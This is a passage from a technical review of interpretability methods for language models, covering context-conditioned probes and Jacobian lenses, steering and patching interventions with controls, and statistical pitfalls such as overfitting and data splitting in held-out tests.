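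Some evidence suggests that the maps contain more than a restatement of the output. They amplify very few directions, and the words closest to those directions often fit the text. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words included "highway" and "exit". Golden also computed a map from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the processing of unrelated sentences. In one example from each of three models, the model then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. But if a single direction dominates a map, its output points in nearly the same direction for almost any input, so mixing it in could amount to adding an ordinary steering vector. The pilot includes no comparison with one.

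### Between one map and one per input

A single formula covers the whole range. Let $c$ describe the context, let $w_0, \dots, w_k$ be fixed vectors of weights, and let the context determine the numbers $g_1(c), \dots, g_k(c)$. The probe's weights are then

$$w(c) = w_0 + g_1(c)\,w_1 + \dots + g_k(c)\,w_k,$$

and its reading of an activation $h$ is $w(c)^\top h$. For a lens, matrices take the place of the vectors. The film review example needs only one term. If $w_0$ is zero, $w_1$ picks out $x$ and $g_1(c)$ is the sign that the instruction sets, the probe is right in every context.

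Different choices of $g$ give the familiar designs:

- **A pooled probe** has constant $g$. This includes the J++ lens, whose cluster weights don't change from one activation to the next.
- **Separate probes** set $g$ to 1 for the current group and 0 for all the others.
- **A gated mixture** uses positive values of $g$ that add up to 1, so a text that is half code and half prose gets a blend of two probes.
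- **Generated weights** come from a second network, called a hypernetwork, which takes in a description of the context and outputs the probe's weights. If its last layer is linear, the numbers entering that layer are the $g$'s and the layer's own weights are the $w$'s.
- **One probe per input** requires as many terms as the activation has numbers. Each $w_j$ then controls one weight, and $w(c)$ can be anything at all.

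The number of fitted parameters differs greatly between these designs. The counts in the table are for activations of width 4,096 and exclude constant terms. Designs that compute $g$ do so from a context vector of the same width.

| Design | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|
| Pooled probe | 4,096 |
| Separate probes for 8 labelled contexts | 32,768 |
| General formula with $k = 4$ | 36,864 |
| Gated mixture of 8 probes | 65,536 |
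| Hypernetwork with 128 hidden units | 1,052,672 |
| One probe for each of 1,000 inputs | 4,096,000 |

The designs at the bottom can easily overfit when trained on only a few thousand labelled texts. These figures are for a probe with one output. A lens that maps to the final layer needs 16.8 million numbers for each matrix in the formula, although researchers compute these from derivatives instead of fitting them to labels.

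The formula describes a linear probe only if $g$ comes from something other than the activation being read. If $g$ depends on $h$, moving $h$ also changes the weights, so $w(c)$ no longer gives the effect of the move. The same problem would arise if researchers used the clusters of a J++ lens to choose a map for each activation, but only for steps that cross from one cluster into another.

Hypernetworks also can't generate very different weights for similar descriptions of the context, as Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2026) point out in *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*. An announcement that it is "opposite day" might barely change a summary of a long conversation and still reverse an effect, so a probe generated from that summary would change too little. The paper's experiments are on predictions from incomplete data, not language models. The best predictor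 in that setting depends on which features are available. With 20 features there are over a million possible combinations, too many for separate predictors, and a single shared predictor has to compromise between them. The paper's hypernetwork came first or second on every image dataset tested and did well on combinations it had never seen in training.

A hypernetwork's training target also matters. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) notes that hypernetworks learn from task performance, without direct supervision on the weights they generate. If the task is to predict labels, the generated weights can rely on correlations just as any other fitted probe can. To capture causal effects, a hypernetwork would have to learn from measured effects, such as Jacobians or the results of interventions.

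### Attention probes

Attention probes already use weights that depend on the input, but they classify texts rather than measure effects. A text has many activations, and a classifier has to combine them into one answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to do this with activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. A probe can average its scores over all tokens, take the highest score, or use only the last token. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

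EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, extended the design to several attention heads. If $a_s$ is the activation at token $s$, head $j$ has a query vector $q_j$, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a value vector $v_j$, which reads the activation:

$$\text{output} = \sum_s \sum_j \alpha_{s,j}\,v_j^\top a_s, \qquad \alpha_{s,j} = \text{softmax}_s\big(q_j^\top a_s + b_j s\big).$$

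The number $b_j$ lets a head attend more to early or late tokens. At token $s$, the probe's weights are $\sum_j \alpha_{s,j}v_j$, which is the general formula with the attention weights as $g$. With one head, the probe's weights always point along $v_1$, and the text can change only their size. They can't reverse because attention weights are positive. With several heads, the text can change their direction too. A probe with eight heads on activations of width 4,096 has 65,544 parameters.

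The results are mixed. According to EleutherAI, the earlier one-head design was at least as accurate as the alternatives on its own data. EleutherAI tested probes on two small Gemma models. On one collection of classification tasks, eight-head probes mostly beat averaging, while one-head probes sometimes won and sometimes lost. On another collection, attention probes were not clearly better than reading the last token alone. An attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe if $b_j$ is very large, so in principle its extra flexibility should never hurt. The training therefore either failed to find the simpler solution or overfitted. EleutherAI also trained the two kinds of probe with different optimisers, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

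### Propositional probes

In an earlier design, one part of a text determines how the probe reads another. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) extracts simple facts from texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Fixed linear probes can detect that a text mentions Greg, Laura, a nurse and a physicist, but they can't tell who is the nurse, because that changes from text to text.

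To match people with attributes, Feng and colleagues compute a similarity between two activations,

$$s(a,b) = a^\top M b,$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix that uses only 50 directions. If $a$ is the activation for "Greg", this is a linear probe on $b$ with weights $M^\top a$. The weights therefore come from another token in the same text, and writing them out gives the general formula with 50 terms.

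To find $M$, they first altered the activations for two people and two countries so that the model could not tell who lived where and had to guess. They then computed the second derivative of the probability of a correct answer, once with respect to a person's activation and once with respect to a country's. This measures how changing one activation alters the effect of changing the other. In the example $y = xc$, the first derivative with respect to $x$ is $c$, which averages to zero. The second derivative, with respect to $x$ and then $c$, is 1 in every context, so averaging does not cancel it. A pooled second derivative can therefore reveal an interaction that a pooled Jacobian misses, provided the researcher knows which two activations to examine. Their computation took about five hours for one relation in a 13-billion-parameter model.

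Feng and colleagues checked the result by intervention. In texts about three people, they swapped two people's activations along the 50 directions, which came from texts about only two people. The model then attributed each person's country to the other. Swapping along randomly chosen directions did not have this effect. But the similarity score did not clearly separate the second person from the third, so the probe may not be reliable for more than two people.

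Feng and colleagues trained the probe on texts built from a template, but it also worked on short stories and their Spanish translations. The facts it found overlapped with the true facts about as much as those found by asking the model directly, though in Spanish it less often got every fact in a text right. When the prompt began with an instruction to answer the opposite, the model's answers got worse but the probe's did not. In Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day test, by contrast, the probe's output reversed along with the model's answers. The stable output in Feng and colleagues' test suggests that the model still stored the right pairings and that the instruction changed only how it used them. They tested only a few situations, so they warn against using the probes to certify that a model is faithful to its input.

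### Where a local derivative misleads

Single-input maps avoid the errors that come from averaging, but they still have the errors that come from using a derivative. An important example is saturation, where a quantity is so close to its limit that small changes barely affect it.

Suppose an attention head attends to two positions, and the first position's score exceeds the second's by 8. The softmax then gives the first position a weight of 0.9997. The derivative of this weight with respect to the score is about 0.0003, so a linear estimate predicts that removing the advantage of 8 would lower the weight by 0.003. The weight would actually fall to 0.5, a drop almost 200 times as large. The linear estimate therefore makes the head look insensitive to the score difference, even though that difference entirely determines the weights.

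Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the derivatives in their analysis tend to underestimate the effect of removing something upstream of a saturated softmax. Conditioning on context does not fix this, because if the attention head is saturated in every text, each single-input Jacobian understates the effect, and so does their average.

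The older technique of integrated gradients replaces the derivative at the input with an average of derivatives along a straight line from zero to the input. For the attention head, averaging over scores from 0 to 8 gives the correct drop. For *ab* at (2, 3), it gives the weights (1.5, 1), the same as halving both derivatives. But in language models, the line passes through inputs that don't resemble any text. In *Jacobian Scopes*, the derivatives at these inputs, near zero, were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, which obscured the role of "Columbia". The method also took about 100 times as much computation, and it scored worse than the Fisher Scope in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

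### From local explanations to a general one

An attribution is local if it explains one output and global if it explains how the model behaves across many inputs. Many local attributions don't automatically add up to a global explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example from their own field, which splits a model's weights into components. Someone could invent a separate component for every text in the training data, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text. Together, the components would reproduce those outputs perfectly but amount to a lookup table. They would fail on any new text and reveal nothing about how the model works, because someone could construct them without looking inside it.

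Computed Jacobians are better than this because they depend on the model's internals. But a researcher who needs a new map for every text has likewise not summarised anything. Bushnaq and colleagues address this by requiring that explanations combine. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Their method enforces this by removing supposedly unimportant components in whatever combination damages the output most. They report that their decomposition of a small model withstands weak versions of this attack but not strong ones, and they don't know how much robustness is enough.

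The general formula offers a similar test for context-conditioned probes. If the Jacobians from many texts differ mainly by a few matrices, and the amount of each to add can be predicted from the context, then a handful of maps and a rule for combining them would replace thousands of separate maps. No such short summary exists if the differences require hundreds of matrices or the amounts cannot be predicted from the context. The 768 Jacobians that Ostrow and colleagues computed for each of their four models would allow a first test.

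No study appears to have tested the general formula on causal effects in this way. Feng and colleagues' interventions establish the role of one set of directions in one kind of relation. *HyperDAS* (2025) comes close with a different approach. It trains a hypernetwork to choose the token positions and construct the directions that represent a concept in Llama3-8B, and evaluates both by intervention. It achieved the best results to date on a benchmark for separating concepts, but the score doesn't measure whether an effect differs between contexts. Its developers also had to guard against the risk that such a powerful method would add information to the model instead of finding what was already there.

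## Interventions: does the relation hold only in its context?

Researchers can test whether a direction has an effect in one context but not in another by changing activations along it in both and comparing the results. A probe's accuracy can't settle this because it doesn't show whether the model uses the direction, and a derivative describes only the effect of small changes. The studies discussed here date from 2026, and most are preprints. Those closest to this test each run part of it.

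### The two-context test

In context A, the model might have to give a film reviewer's opinion, and in context B, the opposite opinion. Researchers fit a direction $v$ on texts from A. They then take texts from both contexts, based on reviews not used in the fitting, and add $\alpha v$ to the activation at one layer. The outcome could be the score of "good" minus the score of "bad".

Let $E_A(v)$ and $E_B(v)$ be the average changes in the outcome, and let $\bar{E}_A$ and $\bar{E}_B$ be the average changes for a set of control directions. The quantity of interest is

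$$D = \big[E_A(v) - \bar{E}_A\big] - \big[E_B(v) - \bar{E}_B\big].$$

There are four possible outcomes:

| Effect in A | Effect in B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supports a relation that is specific to A |
| Yes | Yes | The relation holds in both contexts, unless the effects differ in sign or size |
| No | Yes | The direction can affect the output, but not where researchers fitted it |
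| No | No | The model doesn't use the direction, or the intervention failed |

An effect that is statistically significant in A but not in B is not enough to show that the relation holds only in A. Suppose the effect is 0.30 in A and 0.15 in B, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first is clearly above zero, but the difference between them is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.14, so the two effects could well be equal. Researchers also need to show that some change at the same layer can move the outcome in B. Otherwise the null result there may only mean that the outcome is hard to move.

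The controls are necessary because any large enough change to the activations disturbs a model. Researchers use random directions of the same length as $v$ to measure the effect of disturbance alone. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, a random direction lies mostly along combinations of numbers that hardly vary in real activations, and changes along these may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control is a direction fitted after shuffling the labels randomly among the texts, which reflects the natural variation in activations but not the concept. Researchers then have to rescale this direction to the length of $v$, because the averages of randomly labelled groups differ very little.

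*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses both controls and adds a third, which disturbs the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the fitted direction does. In held-out tests, the fitted directions shifted the target behaviours by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of control produced shifts near zero.

Random directions can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered a model's score for "social" story events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The fitted direction moved the score 18 to 34 points further than the random one did, but comparing it with no steering would have misstated its effect.

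A control is also uninformative if it has no effect on the model's output, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checks whether removing a random direction changes the text. Doing so changed 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but not how often the model showed the behaviour being studied. Removing the fitted direction cut the number of completions with that behaviour from 21 to 9 in the first run and from 23 to 5 in the second.

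### Swapping "Spanish" for "French"

The best-known interventions with pooled directions are the swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Take the J-lens vectors $v_s$ for "Spanish" and $v_t$ for "French". The part of an activation $h$ that lies in the plane of these two vectors is $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$. The swap exchanges the two coordinates and leaves the rest of the activation alone, so the activation changes by

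$$h' - h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The researchers gave it four kinds of task and applied the swap across the tokens of the question. For one Spanish passage, the results were:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
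| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across all eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the answers to the other two hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often for all four kinds, so the readouts did not show this difference.

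The J-lens finds its directions by averaging over contexts, but the effect of a small step along one of them depends on the Jacobian of the text at hand. The effect can therefore be large in one task and close to zero in another, even though a pooled probe reads the direction in the same way in every task.

General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the changed answers, since a random disturbance would rarely turn García Márquez into Victor Hugo. The unchanged answers are harder to interpret. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still infer the language from the Spanish passage. The continuation may not depend on the "Spanish" direction, or it may use copies of that information at positions outside the question.

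A second experiment applied its swap at every position. The model was given eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width, and the swap replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "65" instead of "46", and when asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "S" instead of "F". But it still broke the line in the same place when it continued the passage.

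This null result has a different weakness, since the swap may have been very small. Number words were almost entirely absent from the readouts during the continuation, which suggests that their coordinates were small. If $c_s$ and $c_t$ are both close to zero, swapping them barely changes the activation. The model apparently doesn't use these directions to decide where to break a line, but the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the activation had changed as much as it did in the other task. A test of this would need to add the same fixed vector in both tasks.

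Coordinate size also seems to matter in the other swaps. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question. For example, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures happened when the original concept was only weakly present.

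The successful swaps show how one pooled direction can work across many tasks while making different words more likely in each. On 50 two-step questions, swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In one example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues ran the closest thing to a control of equal size. They split each concept's vector into a part built from J-lens vectors and a remainder, then rescaled both to the same size. Swaps along the J-lens part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

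### Steering between a grid and a ring

In the film review example, where $y = xc$, an intervention can change either the review's verdict $x$ or the context $c$, which determines how the model should use the verdict. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) did something close to changing the context.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B long random walks through a set of 16 nouns. The nouns formed a four-by-four grid in some prompts and a ring in others, and each word in a walk was a neighbour of the one before. The model had to predict the next word, so the correct predictions after a given noun depended on which graph the prompt used. To measure the model's preference, they subtracted the average score of the ring neighbours from the average score of the grid neighbours.

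The first intervention was activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Each patch copied the activation at the last token of a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same noun. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a full shift to the grid preference, the average over 200 pairs was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The layer 30 result is unsurprising because the model has only 32 layers, so a patch there replaces a nearly finished prediction.

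The model might repeat pairs of words it has seen, without working out the graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore scored held-out edges separately. These are pairs of neighbours that never occurred together in the ring prompt. The score was −2.8 at layer 16, 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30, so late patches favoured neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown together. But the patch came from the grid prompt, whose 1,400 tokens had probably covered nearly all of the grid's 24 edges, so the copied activation could reflect simple repetition of pairs from that prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably both repeats transitions and represents the graph.

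Patching replaces the whole activation, including details specific to the prompt. To test a single direction, they subtracted the average activation in 1,000 ring contexts from the average in 1,000 grid contexts, then added multiples of the difference to activations in 500 new ring prompts. The table gives the results on the same scale as before, averaged over layers 20 to 28.

| Multiple added | Grid minus ring | Random direction of equal length | Shuffled labels |
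|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

The direction clearly has an effect that random directions lack. However, adding the actual difference between the averages moves the preference only 9% of the way, and moving it 45% requires adding five times that difference. The shuffled-label result may also be less informative than it looks. Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe matching the length of the random vector but not that of the shuffled one. Without rescaling, the shuffled vector would be very short, because the averages of two randomly chosen groups of 1,000 contexts are almost the same.

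The direction was less effective at moving grid prompts towards the ring, and it did not reliably raise the scores of particular held-out edges. It seems to encode which graph applies but not which particular nouns are neighbours. This is encouraging for context-conditioned probes, which could use such a direction to select the right map. The experiment isn't yet a two-context test, because the direction comes from comparing the contexts. A two-context test would take a direction that shifts predictions towards a noun's grid neighbours in grid prompts and check its effect in ring prompts.

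### Readable directions that the answers do not follow

A probe can read a direction as easily in B as in A even when that direction does not determine the model's answer in B. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight language models yes-or-no questions about causes. They fitted a linear probe only on questions where the facts stated in the prompt agreed with common sense, then applied it to 80 questions where the stated facts contradicted common sense, such as smoking preventing lung cancer. On every model, the probe recovered the answer supported by the prompt in at least 96.9% of cases, but the models themselves answered correctly in only 35% to 52.5%.

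Ding and Zhang tested whether this direction matters in Qwen2.5-7B by removing it and by moving activations along it. They compared the model's next-word probabilities on 30 pairs of commonsense prompts, where one prompt asks whether X causes Y and the other asks whether Y causes X. Removing the direction eliminated 96% of the difference between the two prompts in a pair, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. But moving activations along the direction shifted the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

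The size of the original difference helps explain this. Ding and Zhang measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and found an average of 0.17, about the divergence between a 90% and a 65% chance of "yes". A direction can therefore account for nearly all the difference between two prompts without determining the answer to either. The removal test also used commonsense and nonsense questions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the direction on questions that contradict common sense.

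Ding and Zhang also replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from a matched commonsense question. This corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But they did this at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the activation already largely determines the answer, so much of the improvement may come from transplanting the other question's answer.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.8% when it had to choose between "A" and "B", each labelled with one of the two possible causal directions, but only 26.3% when asked an ordinary yes-or-no question. The same information may affect the output in one format but not in the other, which would be a context-specific effect. To establish that, researchers would need to shift the activations along the probe's direction by the same amount in both formats. They would also need a direction that depends less on how the question is phrased. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that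 theirs partly reflects phrasing, and the probe's accuracy averaged only 67% on unfamiliar phrasings.

*When and How Long?* by Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) reports an even wider gap between what a probe can read and what affects the model's answers. It tests models on questions such as how many days lie between 15 March and 22 June. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe recovered the day of the year almost perfectly from layer 1, but removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about the same as removing random directions. Fadnavis and colleagues then trained a search to find the four-dimensional subspace on which the answers depended most, and removing that subspace cut accuracy from 42% to 0%.

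Results were similar in three other models with up to 9 billion parameters. A probe on Pythia 1.4B was also highly accurate before the model was trained, when it could not yet have learned to calculate with dates. The probe must have decoded dates from the input information that the random initial weights preserved.

Fadnavis and colleagues summarise the gap as the angle between the probe's subspace and the damaging one, which averages 88°. This matches the angle expected between random subspaces. If both have *k* dimensions in a space of *d* dimensions, the average squared cosine is *k/d*, which gives 88.3° for *k* = 2 and *d* = 2,304. Angles near 90° are therefore normal and are weak evidence about effects. The removal experiments are better evidence, because removing a subspace built from the model's derivatives reduced accuracy even though such a subspace was 85.3° from the damaging one.

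Fadnavis and colleagues also come close to a two-context test. On 240 prompts unrelated to calendars, removing the damaging subspace had an average effect of about 3 percentage points, 12.6 times smaller than on the date questions. The subspace thus matters mainly for its own task, but its role there is less clear. Some features aligned with it respond to forms of the verb "to be", which they describe as part of the grammatical frame of the questions. Removing the subspace may therefore disrupt how the model processes the wording of the question rather than how it calculates with dates. Questions with the same wording about distances or prices would be a more demanding context B. Random subspaces are also a lenient control, because a search selected the tested subspace for its importance.

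Some directions that a probe can read also affect the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's direction reversed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for removing a small set of random features. Each probe's direction has to be tested to find out whether it has an effect.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a direction fitted on mixed contexts influenced answers less strongly or less consistently than one fitted in a single context. The single-context direction is not necessarily a better measure of truth, because if the model answers truthfully in that context, the direction may partly encode the answer the model is about to give.

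### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) look for relations among many features at once. They run GPT-2 Medium on reasoning questions from ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each question, they average the layer 12 activations over all tokens. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, to express this average with 13 of 256 features.

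Next, Meherab and colleagues take the 64 most common features and fit a matrix $W$ that predicts each feature from the others. A penalty discourages loops, so that the links form a directed graph. This produces a separate graph for each dataset, each with 226 to 260 links.

To test a graph, they set one feature to zero and measure how much the features it points to change. The 20 features with the most outgoing links had on average 5.7 times as much effect as randomly chosen ones. However, the formula applies this change inside the fitted equations rather than in GPT-2. If feature $i$ has the value $c_i$, setting it to zero changes the prediction for feature $j$ by

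$$|\Delta_j| = |c_i W_{ij}|.$$

The test therefore repeats information already in the graph's weights. The chosen features score well partly because random ones often have no outgoing links, so their measured effect is close to zero. Meherab and colleagues also evaluate each graph on the same 300 questions they used to fit it. All the features describe the same averaged activation at one layer, so GPT-2 doesn't compute any of them from the others, and the links can only show which features tend to occur together.

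Each dataset has its own graph, but Meherab and colleagues don't compare these graphs with a pooled graph or apply one dataset's graph to another. They also trained the autoencoders separately, so the graphs don't share a set of features. To find out whether the relations differ between tasks, researchers would need to use one set of features for all three datasets and test whether separate graphs predict the effects of changing GPT-2's activations on new questions better than a pooled graph does.

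### Large changes and changed codes

Even a well-controlled intervention can create an activation that no text would produce. Suppose an activation's coordinate along some direction lies between 8 and 12 in every text. Removing the direction sets this coordinate to 0, a value that later layers never receive from text. Setting it to its average, 10, avoids that problem. But even when each coordinate is in its usual range, the combination can be abnormal, such as when a coordinate that represents the language is set to "French" in the middle of a Spanish passage.

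Large pushes can also produce misleading null results. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes pushes that made a model favour a particular answer label, whichever option it was attached to. Researchers often alternate which label goes with which option so that a preference for one label doesn't bias the results. Here, this made large effects in opposite directions cancel, so the push appeared to have no effect on average. Reporting results separately for each labelling, and for several sizes of push, would expose such cases.

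If removing a direction in B has no effect, researchers need to check that the information is gone. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe could still recover the relevant fact with 91% to 100% accuracy after an attempt to remove it at layer 24, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether the model uses the fact.

A null result in B can also mean that the model encodes the same concept differently there, as in the example where going from "sun" to "moon" changed a different number in each context. Moving activations along the direction from A then does nothing in B, even if the concept affects the output equally in both. The effect of this fixed direction is context-specific, and a pooled probe would dilute it, but the null result doesn't show that the concept has no effect in B. Directions that reverse during a conversation raise the same problem.

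To check whether the code changes between contexts, researchers can fit a second direction in B and test both directions in both contexts. If each direction works only in the context where it was fitted, and both change the output in the same way, the code has probably changed while the relation has stayed the same. If the second direction has no effect in B either, a context-specific relation becomes more plausible, although the fit may have missed the right direction.

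When contexts differ only in an instruction, researchers can place the instruction after the film review and change the activation at the review's last token. Information in a transformer only moves forwards, so the original activation is identical whichever instruction follows. If the same change has different effects under different instructions, the difference must come from how the model uses the activation afterwards, not from how the activation encodes information.

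## Held-out tests: telling a context-specific effect from overfitting

A probe overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data and so does worse on new data. Context-conditioned probes are especially prone to this because each context's map is fit to fewer examples, the maps together have more parameters, and researchers often choose which contexts to compare after seeing some results. Held-out data can expose overfitting only if researchers don't use it to make any choices, including which contexts to compare.

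### Forty perfect probes on noise

Suppose we have 20,000 activations of width 4,096, with 500 from each of 40 contexts. We label each activation "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, so the labels are unrelated to the activations. A probe for one context needs weights $w$ such that $w^\top h_i$ is +1 for every activation $h_i$ labeled "yes" and −1 for every one labeled "no". That makes 500 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the context's 500 activations are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. All 40 probes can therefore score 100% on their own training examples, although they would average 50% on new ones.

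A pooled probe can't do this. Suppose the $n$ activations are in general position, which means that any $d$ of them are linearly independent, where $d$ is the width. Of the $2^n$ possible labellings, a linear probe without a constant term can separate

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

When $n$ is no larger than $d$, the probe can fit all $2^n$ labellings. With 20,000 activations, the fraction of labellings it can fit equals the probability of at most 4,095 heads in 19,999 coin tosses, which is below 1 in $10^{1500}$. Adding a constant term raises the dimension by one and hardly changes these results.

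The pooled probe still fits some of the noise. If we fit it by least squares and no small set of examples dominates the fit, its expected training accuracy on random labels is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{d/(n-d)}\big)$ for $n > d$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Training examples | Accuracy on the training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 50% |
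| 8,192 | 84% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 69% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 58% | 50% |

Researchers usually penalise large weights, which reduces overfitting, but training accuracy remains poor evidence for either kind of probe.

Testing on new examples removes this inflation, but picking the best result brings some of it back. If we test each of the 40 probes on 100 new examples, their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the best will typically score about 61%. If we also try 32 layers for each context, the best score could approach 66%, or somewhat less because neighbouring layers give similar results. Someone who reports only the best context and layer will appear to have found a weak context-specific relation.

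Choosing contexts by their measured effects can make random variation look like a context-specific effect. Suppose a direction's measured effect varies randomly between texts, following a normal distribution with mean zero. If we put the texts with positive effects in one group and those with negative effects in another, the difference between the groups' averages will account for about 64% of the variance. The groups look very different, but we can't place a new text in either without first measuring its effect. A context needs a rule that assigns texts to it without using the effect we want to explain.

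### Where Jacobian methods can overfit

Averaged Jacobians are not fitted to labels, but each cluster's average still has sampling error. With $n$ texts split equally into $K$ clusters and a variation of $W$ within each cluster, sampling error alone produces an expected variation of $(K-1)W/n$ between the cluster averages. Separate maps help only if the real variation between clusters, $B$, exceeds this amount.

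To remove this false difference, we can split each group's texts into two halves and compute the averages separately in each half. With superscripts for the halves and $p_k$ for the share of texts in group $k$, the estimate of the difference between groups is

$$\hat{B} = \sum_k p_k\,\big(J_k^{(1)}v - J^{(1)}v\big)\cdot\big(J_k^{(2)}v - J^{(2)}v\big).$$

A real deviation from the pooled average points the same way in both halves, so the product is positive. Sampling errors in the two halves are unrelated, so their products average to zero. The estimate is therefore correct on average, provided the halves share no texts and nobody used the Jacobians to form the groups.

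We must also choose the number of clusters. More clusters always fit the texts at hand better, even if the contexts make no difference. The table shows the mean squared error in predicting a text's own effect from its group's average, for 64 texts in groups that don't really differ.

| Groups | Error on the texts used for fitting | Error on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 *W* | 1.02 *W* |
| 8 | 0.88 *W* | 1.13 *W* |
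| 32 | 0.50 *W* | 1.50 *W* |

Sample-size recommendations for pooled lenses don't carry over to clusters. About 100 texts are enough for a usable pooled lens, but splitting them into eight equal clusters would leave only 12 or 13 texts in each.

Sampling error seems small for a pooled lens. In *J-space, open models*, Elie reports experiments that an AI agent ran largely on its own. They compare two lenses by the pattern of similarities among each lens's vectors for 4,096 common words, where a score of 1 means identical patterns. Two independent fits of the same model scored about 0.997, while two different models scored about 0.5 to 0.7. A comparison of contexts could use the same kind of baseline. If a lens for code and a lens for prose agree as closely as two independent lenses for code do, there is no sign of a difference between the contexts. However, a single score for all 4,096 words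 could miss a difference in a few of them.

The weights of the J++ lens are fitted to labels, so a fair test of the weights needs tasks that were not used to choose them, as in the backdoor study by Petrowitsch and colleagues.

Researchers also choose which layers to read, which words count as a success and how high a word must rank. With 36 layers, five word lists and four cutoffs, there are 720 possible scores. The filter that Yan and colleagues propose adds another setting, the fraction of position pairs to keep.

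Held-out tests can't catch some errors. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of lenses on Hugging Face, describes four failed attempts to match the standard fitting conventions, such as whether a layer's number refers to the residual stream before or after that layer. Every attempt gave plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the mistakes. The collection also tracks the same 32 random directions at every stage of training, so the choice of directions can't create apparent changes in the model. Comparisons between contexts could likewise use the same directions in every context.

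### Splitting the data

Activations from the same text resemble each other because they share its topic and style. Suppose we take 40 texts with 100 tokens each, toss a coin to label each text, and give all its tokens that label. If we divide the tokens at random into training and test sets, nearly every text will appear in both. A probe can then score close to 100% on the test tokens by identifying which text each token came from. If we instead put all of a text's tokens in the same set, the probe's expected score is 50%.

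The similarity also makes a dataset smaller than it looks. For $n$ tokens in texts of $m$ tokens each, with a correlation of $r$ between measurements from the same text, the number of independent measurements for estimating an average is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With 64 texts of 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.1 between tokens in the same text, the 6,400 tokens give about as much information as 590 independent ones. Error bars calculated as if every token were independent would be about three times too narrow.

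Different texts that share an item must also go on the same side of the split. In the film review example, researchers might present each review with both instructions. Both versions must then stay together, along with any paraphrases or translations, or the probe could identify the review instead of its verdict. The same applies to a statement and its negation, and to prompts that differ only in a name.

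Researchers also need a third set for choosing settings. They fit the maps on one set, choose the layer and the number of clusters on another, and test on the last only after making every choice. *JLD* (2026), a study that adapts the J-lens to judge how different two images look, evaluated 245 configurations on development data. It chose the simplest configuration within 0.005 of the best score, which scored 0.915 compared with 0.916. The labelled data affected only the settings, since the lens came from derivatives. Preferring simpler configurations limits how much such a search can overfit to noise, but the final score still has to come from data the search didn't use.

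### Controls for labels, contexts and flexibility

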